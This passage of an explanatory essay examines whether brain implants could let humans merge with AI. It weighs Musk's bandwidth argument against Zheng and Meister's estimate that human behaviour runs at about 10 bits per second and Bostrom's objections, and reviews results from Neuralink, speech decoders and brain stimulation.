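People might also live well without being needed. The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. He considers whether people should become cyborgs to keep up with machines, but prefers a future where they find meaning in games and virtual worlds. Millions of people still enjoy chess, for example, though computers have outplayed the best human players for about two decades.

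Such a life would need an income other than wages, such as from shares in AI companies or taxes on them. It would also depend on the machines, or their owners, letting people keep it. *The Silent Consensus* concedes that humans might benefit greatly if the machines held them in high regard. Chalmers, too, finds life as an inferior more attractive if the machines put human happiness first, though he would still much rather be their peer. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects that AI could give most people more meaningful lives than they have today, but warns that this is not guaranteed.

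The strength of people's reasons to merge depends partly on whether they care more about comfort or control. Someone who mainly wants a secure and interesting life could get it from a share of the machines' output, without an implant. Others would see even a very comfortable life as a loss if they had no influence over the future. Altman seems to be one of them, since The Straits Times quotes him calling a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency "a terrible sales pitch". People who agree with him have reason to consider merging, but at least as much reason to support limits on AI, which could protect human control without anyone having to catch up with a superintelligence.

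## Is the speed of input and output what limits human thought?

Merging can keep people in charge only if it makes them think much better or much faster. Elon Musk hopes to achieve this by speeding up communication. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports his argument that people have already partly merged with their devices, because phones and computers form a "digital tertiary layer" on top of the mind. The two older layers are the limbic system, which deals with emotion, and the cortex. He told an interviewer in 2024 that "you're actually already a cyborg", according to *Merging with AI* on the fan site muskwiki.

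The third layer is fast, but people can reach it only through their fingers and speech, which are slow. Musk said in the same interview that this slow output would weaken the link between humans and computers, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his brainchip patients will soon outperform a pro gamer*. A Neuralink implant would bypass both. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he hopes for 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

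### Measuring human behaviour in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each further question doubles the number of possibilities it can separate, so 10 bits pick out one item from 1,024, and 20 bits one from about a million. If some possibilities are likelier than others, the average answer carries less information. The mathematician Claude Shannon measured this average with a quantity called entropy:

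H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and Σ means adding up the terms for all the possibilities. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, but a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten gives about 0.47 bits. An information rate is the number of bits conveyed per second.

Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, applied this measure to human behaviour in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A recording of every twitch of a typist's fingers would contain a huge number of bits, so they count only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key a millisecond later does not.

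An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes 10 characters a second. If a typist chose among 32 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and each character adds only about 1 bit. The calculation is therefore:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

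Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement, because finger speed might be the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The American champion Tommy Cherry needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. He spent about as long looking at the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the main limit, the turning should have taken much longer than the looking.

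Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from nearly a century of research and competitions:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Following spoken English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
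| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes the psychologist Hick's 1952 lamp experiment, in which he varied the number of choices and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number. Each doubling of the number of choices added about the same delay, so people gained information at a constant rate however hard the task was.

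Far more information enters through the senses. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in an eye about 1.6 billion together. Zheng and Meister therefore put sensory input at roughly a billion bits per second, 100 million times the rate of behaviour. The ratio depends on where one measures the input. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that the retina sends only about 10 million bits per second to the brain, which is still a million times the rate of typing.

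### Would a faster cable speed up thought?

Zheng and Meister infer that a faster connection to a computer would not speed up human thought. Perceiving, remembering and acting all seem to run at similar speeds, so the connection could not carry thoughts faster than the brain forms them. They predict that Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Many people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion" and explain that a person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which feels like being able to think them all at once.

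If they are right, an implant can't close the gap in speed between people and AI. They expect machines to take over driving, for example, and engineers to then rebuild the roads for drivers that process thousands of bits per second. People would be wise to keep off those roads. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

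Musk's own figures are also evidence against the idea that the speed of input and output is what limits human thought. muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes his estimate that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. A typist can already send ten times that, so the average must be low mainly because people spend most of the day asleep, silent or busy with something else. At the million bits per second that Musk hopes for, a user could transmit the text of about two novels every second, but could not think of the words that fast.

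Slow output does have a cost when someone already knows what they want to say. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which models how people work with AI agents, gives the time for an exchange of I bits as

t = αI/ρ_in + (1−α)I/ρ_out

where α is the share that flows from the person to the agent, ρ_in is the rate at which the person can send, and ρ_out the rate at which they can take in the reply. Suppose each side has 12,000 bits to convey, and the person speaks at 20 bits per second and reads at 40. Speaking takes ten minutes and reading five. An instant outgoing link would cut the exchange from fifteen minutes to five, provided that the whole instruction was already in the person's head. Someone who works out what they want while they are talking would save much less.

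In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes between what electrodes can record, what software can decode, and what a person means to say. A brain may prepare several words and use one, or prepare a movement and cancel it. An implant that transmitted all of these would send more data without expressing more of the user's intentions. Better decoding can still make communication faster, for example by predicting the intended word and correcting errors. But as the link improves, the speed of communication depends increasingly on how quickly the user chooses and confirms what to communicate.

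The existing measurements can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain, because they all come from people using their ordinary bodies. Jiang leaves open whether such a stream exists but gives a reason to doubt it. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, yet the timing of their main electrical rhythms hardly changed. One possible explanation is that brains have to coordinate with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. A brain that evolved to control a body may have gained little from planning thousands of times faster than the body could move.

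### What the count leaves out

Estimates of the information rate of speech depend on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for sounds and about 13 for words. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the higher figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. Other methods give lower results. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control, which selects what reaches the conscious mind, at 3 to 4 bits per second.

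These differences matter to psychologists but do little to support Musk's case. Even if the true figure were 50 bits per second instead of 10, a million bits per second would still be 20,000 times more than a person could use.

Unconscious control is a more serious omission. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told *The New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, made a rough calculation in a blog post. If each of 14 groups of joints can take 10 positions, recording a person's posture 10 times a second takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

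That figure is closer to an upper bound than a measurement. It treats every combination of positions as equally likely, but a knee that is bent now will probably still be bent a tenth of a second later. Treating every key on a keyboard as equally likely is the same mistake. And if the body can convey that much more information than the mind uses, the body is not what limits the mind.

People can nevertheless act on information they never consciously notice. *The biological function of consciousness* describes an experiment in which two researchers swung a hammer at a briefly lit point. They did not see the flash when it came during a rapid eye movement, but they hit the spot as quickly and accurately as when they saw it. Leukel, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2012) reported in *Subconscious Visual Cues during Movement Execution Allow Correct Online Choice Reactions* that unseen cues could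 also guide a choice made during a reaching movement, though they tested only ten people.

Zheng and Meister suggest that blind people could manage with a computer that describes their surroundings aloud, because nobody extracts more than about 10 bits per second from a scene. A description might be enough to find a chair, but it would be little help in catching a ball. The hammer experiment suggests that this is because some tasks need a fast, continuous stream of visual information that never passes through conscious thought.

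They also considered whether the brain stores much more than people notice. They used the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. The kittens saw edges whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180, and a brain needs only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, to learn that fact completely. This is good evidence that some kinds of unconscious learning store little information. It doesn't show that unconscious processing uses little information from moment to moment, which is the rate that matters for connecting a machine to it.

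It is uncertain how much such processing can achieve. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* reanalysed 16 brain-scanning studies and argues that researchers have probably overestimated it. The studies typically showed that people couldn't report a stimulus better than chance, even though their brain activity responded to it. But researchers had not directly compared the sensitivity of the two measures, so the scans may have contained no more information than the reports.

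### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected brain implants as a route to superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the visual cortex is highly adapted to interpreting them. In his view, the slow step in human thought is making sense of data, so supplying it faster would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at interpreting it. Interpretation uses almost the whole brain, so he argued that upgrading it would amount to building an artificial mind.

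Bostrom argued that knowledge can't be copied straight into a brain as files are copied between computers, because brains have no standard format for storing it. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, which depends on its owner's experiences, and spreads each idea over large, overlapping networks of neurons. The pattern that stands for "inflation" in an economist's brain would mean nothing in a student's. To share the idea, they need a common set of symbols. Language already provides one, but the student still has to work out what the words mean.

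Jiang makes a similar point about physical skills. A pattern of activity copied from a concert pianist would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice, but Jiang doubts that it could replace practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts into a brain.

Bostrom conceded that a device might translate between one brain's patterns and another's, but he thought building it would probably require human-level AI. In 2014 this was a good reason to expect AI to arrive before implants could make anyone superintelligent. It is a weaker objection to merging with an AI that already exists, since that AI could do the translating. The AI would still need a way to read from and write to perhaps billions of individual neurons, and by the time engineers had built the hardware for this,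 machines might be far ahead of humans.

A brain might instead learn to interpret the device's signals itself, much as a baby learns to see. Bostrom answered that a brain able to do this could learn the same signals from a screen or loudspeaker, without surgery.

### Adding thought instead of widening the channel

The best reply to these objections is that a link might bypass conscious attention, or add new processing that works alongside the brain's own. This reply no longer assumes that people have thoughts waiting for a faster way out. The figure of 10 bits per second describes the behaviour of a whole person, and far more information passes between parts of the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, and that the visual cortex analyses the image in about 10,000 modules at once. None of this requires conscious attention, and Kurzweil's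 cloud-connected cortex would add processing of roughly this kind.

Output rate is also a poor measure of the quality of the thought behind it. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits by choosing one, whether the player is a beginner or a world champion. Even grandmasters consider lines of play one after another. An implant that examined thousands of them in parallel and made the good ones seem promising could turn a weak player into a strong one without increasing the number of bits conveyed by each move.

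A player who received moves from a chess program through an earpiece would also play good moves. The implant's analysis would count as the player's own thinking only if it worked as closely with the brain as Kurzweil's extra cortex is meant to.

Zheng and Meister's paper gives a strong reason to doubt that adding artificial neurons would easily speed up human thought. The brain doesn't appear to be short of processing power. A simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons can reproduce simple decisions, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Yet people still pursue one train of thought at a time, and nobody knows why. If the limit comes from how the brain is organised, the same bottleneck could slow artificial neurons as well as natural ones.

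Meister suspects the neurons are needed to keep changing which few bits get through, as when a driver glances from the mirror to the speedometer to the road. He told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that experimenters have barely explored this because they usually have people or animals repeat one task. Studies of rapid switching might show what the limit is and whether an implant could get around it.

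### An experiment that could decide

Musk's version of the claim is easier to test. Researchers could recruit people who speak and type normally but already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, such as patients awaiting epilepsy surgery. Each volunteer would make choices that software could not predict and convey them by speech, by typing and through the electrodes. Only choices that the volunteer confirmed would count. If the implant's rate rose far above the same person's speech, and kept rising as researchers used more electrodes, the brain would be producing choices faster than speech can convey them. If the rate levelled off near the speed of speech despite accurate decoding, Zheng and Meister would be right. Tests on paralysed patients can't settle the question, because an implant may help them just by replacing a damaged channel.

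Testing whether a link can add thought would require a different trial. Half the volunteers would receive help from an AI system through an implant, and the other half would receive the same help through a screen or an earpiece. After months of practice, everyone would solve unfamiliar problems while holding a demanding conversation. If the implant group solved harder problems while still following the conversation, and could later explain their solutions, the implant would have done something that ordinary senses could not. Equal results would support Bostrom's argument.

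To avoid the error in the brain-scanning studies, the researchers would also have to measure what the volunteers noticed as carefully as what they used. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* recommends keeping the method of presentation the same and varying only the complexity of the task. That would show whether unconscious help stops at reflexes like the hammer blow or extends to reasoning. The main obstacle is ethical, because a full trial would require brain surgery on healthy people before anyone knew whether an implant could outperform an earpiece.

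## What have brain implants achieved?

Surgeons have given brain implants almost only to people with serious illnesses or injuries. Some now control a cursor about as well as other people do with a mouse, and one man with paralysis has used his implant to communicate nearly two million words. Both achievements depend on reading signals from the brain. Merging humans with machines would also require sending information into the brain, which engineers can so far do only crudely.

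### From electrode to cursor

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode can detect a neuron's spikes from roughly a tenth of a millimetre away. Implants that let a person control a computer usually record from the motor cortex, the strip of brain that directs movement. This area stays active when a paralysed person tries to move a hand, although the command never reaches the muscles.

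A program called a decoder works out which movement the person intended. In a simple decoder, the speed of a cursor to the right is

v = Σ w × (f − b)

where f is the number of spikes per second at an electrode, b is the usual number at rest, w is the electrode's weight, and Σ means adding up the results for all the electrodes. Suppose one electrode has a weight of 0.2 and its rate rises from 10 spikes per second to 30. Another has a weight of −0.3 and its rate falls from 20 to 10. The cursor then moves right at 4 + 3, or 7 centimetres per second. A separate set of weights controls vertical movement.

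The software sets the weights by matching brain activity to a known intention while the user tries to move towards targets on a screen. The match gradually gets worse because electrodes shift and neurons change their behaviour, so users have to recalibrate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a simple decoder with a neural network cut one man's cursor calibration from about 17 minutes a day to 9.

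Researchers often test cursor control on a grid of tiles, where the user has to click whichever tile lights up. A common way to score it is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of tiles. On the 14-by-14 grid that Card and colleagues used, a correct click is worth about 7.6 bits. Their participant scored 2.9 bits per second, or one correct click every 2.6 seconds. A larger grid gives more bits for each click, so scores from different laboratories are only roughly comparable.

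### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull and has about 1,000 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the motor cortex. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive one.

Within weeks, most of the threads slipped out of Arbaugh's brain tissue. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports Musk's estimate that only 10% to 15% of the implant still worked. Engineers compensated by making the decoder more sensitive to the remaining signals, and by May 2024 Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, more than before the threads moved. Three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study had reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second.

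The company then changed how it placed the threads. The signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's announcements. Neuralink also says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device. Some participants have typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. In an academic trial described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, a person with a spinal cord injury typed at 22 words per minute in a similar way, with errors in 1.6% of words.

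In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record for cursor control of 11.32 bits per second. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) attributes the record to a participant known as P15 and gives the company's previous record as 10.39. On a 30-by-30 grid, the new score would mean 69 correct clicks a minute.

The record came from a decoder trained in a new way. Neuralink's participants had used their implants for more than 50,000 hours, but most of the recordings had no labels showing what the person was trying to do. The company first trained an AI model to find stable patterns in this unlabelled activity, then matched the activity to movements. For some users, calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, according to a company post reproduced by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026).

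Neuralink had three participants at the start of 2025, 21 by January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the company's first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. According to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last. The implant remains experimental, and a successful trial would not guarantee approval.

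### Turning attempted speech into words

Speech decoders work on the same principle. When someone tries to make a "p" sound, the motor cortex produces a recognisable pattern even if the lips don't move properly. Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, built a system in which a neural network estimates the probability of each of the 39 basic sounds of American English every 80 milliseconds. Language models then convert these estimates into the most probable sequence of words, much as dictation software does with a recording.

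Early systems were slow or had small vocabularies. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review, describes a man who had lost his speech after a stroke and communicated at 15.2 words per minute. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, published that result in 2021. Two much faster systems followed in 2023. Pat Bennett, a woman with ALS, a neurodegenerative disease, reached 62 words per minute at Stanford. She trained the decoder by repeating sentences in about 25 four-hour sessions, according to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*. The San Francisco team reached 78 words per minute with another stroke patient, but its system had a far smaller vocabulary than Bennett's.

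Each row of the table describes tests on a single person.

| Team and year of publication | Electrodes | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2021 | 128, on the brain's surface | 15 | 50 | 26% |
| Stanford, 2023 | 256, in the cortex | 62 | 125,000 | 24% |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 253, on the brain's surface | 78 | 1,024 | 25% |
| Davis, 2026, speaking aloud | 256, in the cortex | 31 | 125,000 | under 1% |
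| Davis, 2026, mouthing silently | 256, in the cortex | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5% |

Accuracy has improved the most since 2023. An error in every fourth word makes many sentences useless, but the Davis system makes few enough mistakes for ordinary conversation. It was more than 99% accurate in tests where the participant tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words per minute. He found mouthing the words silently less tiring and much faster, but it produced more errors.

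He has ALS and was 45 when he joined the trial. Before the implant, he could communicate at only 6 or 7 words per minute, through an expert interpreter or a head-controlled mouse. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute.

The decoder made more mistakes in his everyday conversation than in the tests. He marked 53% of sentences as completely right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right. One sentence he rated mostly right was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A language model tends to turn an unclear signal into plausible English, which makes some errors harder for a listener to notice.

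Each morning his carers spent about 20 minutes connecting wires to sockets that pass through his scalp, and he could not use the system away from home because its four computers sat on a wheeled cart. Other teams are trying to remove these restrictions. The implant company Paradromics has begun a speech trial. News India Times' *She lost her voice* reports that the first participant, a 68-year-old woman from Michigan, has more than 400 electrodes and a wire under the skin leading to a wireless transmitter in her chest.

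Neuralink has a speech trial too, with a stated aim of 140 words per minute. Natural conversation runs at about 160, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. On Zheng and Meister's estimate of about five bits per word, the Davis participant averages fewer than 5 bits per second. That is a large improvement for him, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly with his implant than without it.

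### Can an implant read silent thoughts?

Attempted speech takes effort from muscles or the nerves that drive them. Decoding inner speech, the words people silently say to themselves, could be less tiring and perhaps faster. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz and colleagues tested inner speech decoding with four people who had ALS or had had a stroke. They found that imagined words produce a weaker version of the brain activity for attempted words. Their decoder worked in real time with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but its best accuracy was only 74%.

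The participants deliberately imagined sentences that the researchers gave them. The decoder could also pick up traces of numbers when people silently counted shapes, which raised the worry that an implant might reveal private thoughts. As a safeguard, the researchers made the decoder respond only after the user imagined a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

Neuralink showed its own version in September 2026. In a 23-second video, Kenneth Shock, a man with ALS, imagines saying "I love you", and a computer speaks the words in a copy of his former voice. iXBT's *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) explains that the device needs a deliberate mental act and can't read spontaneous thoughts or memories. The video includes only one short phrase, so it gives little evidence of the device's speed or accuracy.

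Musk hopes eventually for "conceptual telepathy", in which people exchange ideas without words. Inner-speech decoders don't yet bring this goal much closer, because they record from the motor cortex, which represents how to say a word. An implant that conveyed a half-formed idea would probably have to record from other parts of the brain, where each person's patterns are harder to interpret.

### Sending signals into the brain

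An electrode writes to the brain by passing a small current through the tissue. Each pulse activates many neurons at once, probably hundreds or thousands at the higher currents. A natural sight or touch activates a much more precise combination of cells. The pulses make the person see or feel something, but the sensation is usually simple and can be strange.

Restoring touch has produced the clearest practical benefit. In a 2021 study in *Science*, Flesher and colleagues worked with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. Sensors in the robot's fingers triggered other electrodes in the part of his brain that registers touch, so he felt pressure in his own hand. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2, mainly because he spent less time trying to grip it. In 2025, Valle and colleagues stimulated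 several electrodes in timed patterns, which let two people with spinal cord injuries feel edges, curves and movement across the skin.

Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see spots of light, called phosphenes. Fernández and colleagues (2021) implanted 96 electrodes in a 57-year-old blind woman for six months. When they stimulated several at once, she could identify some letters and the boundaries of objects. A healthy eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres.

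Phosphenes don't combine neatly into a picture as pixels do. Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) got around this by stimulating electrodes one after another, as if tracing a letter on the person's palm. A blind participant recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. That would be less than 7 bits per second even if each shape were equally likely to be any of the 26 letters, and the actual rate was lower because the experiment used far fewer shapes.

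Implants can also be placed in the eye. In a trial published by Holz and colleagues in 2025, surgeons put a light-sensitive chip with 378 pixels under the retina of each of 38 people with a common form of age-related sight loss. After a year, 26 of the 32 people still available for testing could see substantially better, and many could read letters again. The chip needs a working optic nerve. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant could help people without one by stimulating the visual cortex directly. In September 2024 the FDA gave Blindsight a designation that speeds up review, but Tesla Mag reported that the company had not announced a date for a human trial.

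Experiments on memory have produced mixed results. The subjects are usually epilepsy patients whose doctors have already placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region, both essential for memory, in 49 patients and found that it made their memory worse. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) tried a more selective method with 25 patients who were learning lists of words. A computer monitored each patient's brain activity and stimulated a different area, at the side of the brain, only when it predicted that the patient was about to forget a word. Recall improved by about 15%, the equivalent of remembering 23 words instead of 20.

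That is useful evidence that stimulation can help, but it worked by putting the brain in a better state for learning words the patient was already looking at. The computer didn't supply any of the words. Nobody has used an implant to put a fact, a skill or a line of reasoning into a person's head, and for people to think directly with an AI system, its conclusions would have to reach them in some such form.

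### Avoiding open surgery

Few healthy people would accept an operation through the skull for a modest benefit. The company Synchron instead threads a device with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck until it rests in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people had received it in its Australian and American trials by 2024. They could select items on a screen, but 16 electrodes inside a vein pick up much less detail than a thousand inside the cortex.

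Magnetic sensors outside the head can read more. Dolan's *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* describes an experiment in which researchers at Meta and their colleagues recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy people while they typed memorised sentences. Their decoder got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant. For a second version, Meta recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each and collected about 22,000 sentences. The volunteers were moving their fingers, so the experiments don't show that the method would work for someone who can't move. The scanner is also far too bulky to wear.

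Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to do much better without putting an implant in brain tissue. It raised $250 million in January 2026, and OpenAI was the largest single investor, according to *Merge Labs* (Rienzo, 2026). The company plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, and to send information in and out with methods such as ultrasound, which reaches deep into the brain.

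Parts of this plan have experimental support. Sumner Norman, a founder of Merge Labs, and his colleagues showed in 2021 that they could use ultrasound to predict which way monkeys were about to move their eyes or hands. They scanned through an opening in the skull and measured blood flow, which takes a second or more to respond to neurons. Another founder, Mikhail Shapiro, has developed proteins that make cells visible to ultrasound. If users' neurons had to produce such proteins, users would probably need gene therapy, which has its own risks. Merge Labs has not yet shown that its planned system can read from or write to a human brain.

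Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil advises, was still experimenting on animals in September 2026. Its inhaled nanoparticles would travel from the nose into the brain and exchange signals with a device worn on the head. Kozielski and colleagues showed in 2021 that particles that turn a magnetic field into an electric one can stimulate neurons in freely moving mice, but they injected the particles into the brain. Subsense also has to get enough particles through the nose, deliver them to the right places and read signals back from them. It would then have to show that the particles remain safe for years or that the body can clear them.

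### From a thousand neurons to 86 billion

Even the best implants record from a tiny part of the brain. A device that records 1,000 neurons would have to improve 86-millionfold to reach all of the brain's roughly 86 billion:

log₂(86,000,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 26.4 doublings

Stevenson and Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that pace, 26.4 doublings would take 195 years.

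Implants for people have improved slightly faster. The first patient in the BrainGate trials received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024. That is about 3.4 doublings in 20 years, or one every six years. At that rate, reaching the whole brain would still take more than 150 years. These figures count electrodes, and one electrode may pick up several neurons or none. Neuralink plans to increase the number to 3,000, about one and a half more doublings.

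Some devices are ahead of that trend. PC Gamer's *A new brain-computer interface from the co-founder of Neuralink* describes one with 4,096 electrodes, but they lie on the surface of the brain, where each usually records the combined activity of many neurons. Since 2021, researchers have used microscopes to record about a million neurons at once in mice. That is a thousand times as many as a typical human implant records, but the method requires a window in the skull and neurons genetically modified to glow when active. It also can't record neurons far below the brain's surface.

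A merger might not need every neuron. Most neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement, and the cerebral cortex has about 16 billion. Leaving out everything but the cortex would save fewer than three doublings. A representative sample would save many more, and it might be enough because neighbouring neurons often carry overlapping information. A sample of a million neurons is ten doublings away, or 60 years at the pace of human implants since 2004.

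Nobody knows how large a sample of neurons would be enough. Good cursor control needs only a few hundred working electrodes, but it involves just movement in two dimensions and a click. A January 2026 paper on the motor cortex, listed among Neuralink's publications, found that estimates of the number of independent patterns in its activity keep rising as researchers record more neurons. Some of those patterns may not matter for what a person wants to do. If many do matter, a small sample would miss part of what the brain is doing, even in the region engineers understand best.

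AI could break the trend in two ways. It already extracts more information from the same electrodes, as in the Davis and Neuralink decoders, so a given level of performance requires fewer of them. It could also help engineers design better chips, materials and surgical robots, and a new method could replace electrodes altogether. Human engineers achieved the historical rate with modest funding and very few patients. Both are changing quickly. The number of Neuralink participants, for example, has grown about tenfold in less than two years.

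To record every neuron by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, the number of neurons recorded at once would have to double about every nine months, which would be an extraordinary acceleration. Reaching a million neurons by then would require doubling roughly every two years, which seems much more plausible with help from AI. But more electrodes damage more tissue and produce more heat, and the brain tolerates only slight warming. AI may find ways around these problems within months, but long-term safety trials would still take years.

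These projections also cover only reading neural activity. Stimulating a million chosen neurons at the right moments would be harder, because it would require knowing what each one does in that person's brain.

### Has any implant made a healthy person better than normal?

Neuralink comes closest to claiming this, having said that its record of 11.32 bits per second exceeded the performance of most able-bodied people. Tesla Mag reports the company's figure for an average able-bodied person using a mouse as 8 to 10 bits per second, so P15, the participant with paralysis who set the record, did between 13% and 42% better than average.

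This is not yet enhancement in the relevant sense, because the comparison is between a practised participant's best result and the average person's score, and people improve at such tasks with training. A healthy user would gain something only if the implant beat their own hand after the same amount of practice. This could happen, because a signal taken from the brain avoids the short delay while muscles move the arm, but the benefit would be a slightly quicker cursor. On 30 October 2026 Musk predicted that within a few years Neuralink's implant would be faster than the fastest human speech and typing. If that happened, it would be much stronger evidence of enhancement.

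Paradromics reports a far higher rate for its implant, more than 200 bits per second. The company measured this in sheep, using their brain activity to identify the sounds they were hearing. The result shows that the hardware can carry a lot of information, but not how fast a person could make deliberate choices, which is the subject of the dispute about 10 bits per second.

The memory experiments don't show enhancement either. Epilepsy often impairs memory, and the researchers compared patients' results with and without stimulation. A patient whose recall improves by 15% may still remember less than a healthy person of the same age. The same treatment might not help someone who already learns well, or might disrupt their memory, as stimulation did in the 2016 study.

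Very few healthy people have tried an implant. In 2002 the British engineer Kevin Warwick had surgeons connect 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm. An ultrasonic sensor linked to the electrodes let him roughly judge the distance of nearby objects while blindfolded, which people normally can't do. A sensor that vibrated against his skin could have given him much the same information. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, a pioneer of speech implants, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain so that he could study them. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons removed most of the device within a few months.

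Animal experiments give more reason for optimism about new senses. Thomson and colleagues (2013) attached infrared detectors to rats and connected them to the part of the brain that processes touch. Rats can't see infrared light, but after about a month of training they could follow it to find water. An adult brain can therefore learn to use a kind of signal it did not evolve to receive. No comparable experiment has shown that an implant can make an animal or a person reason better.

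The lack of evidence in people is partly due to medical ethics. Brain surgery can cause bleeding, infection and stroke, so regulators allow experimental implants mainly for patients with much to gain. A safer device might allow proper trials on healthy volunteers. For now, the people who benefit from implants are recovering some of the abilities they lost to illness or injury, and their gains provide little evidence of how far a healthy mind could be extended.

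## Can drugs, stimulation, training or genes raise human intelligence?

Far more healthy people have tried to improve their thinking without surgery than with it. Students take stimulants before exams, companies sell brain-training games, and some parents now pay to learn which of their embryos has the highest predicted IQ. The gains supported by good evidence amount to a few IQ points, and the evidence is strongest for schooling.

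### How researchers measure a gain

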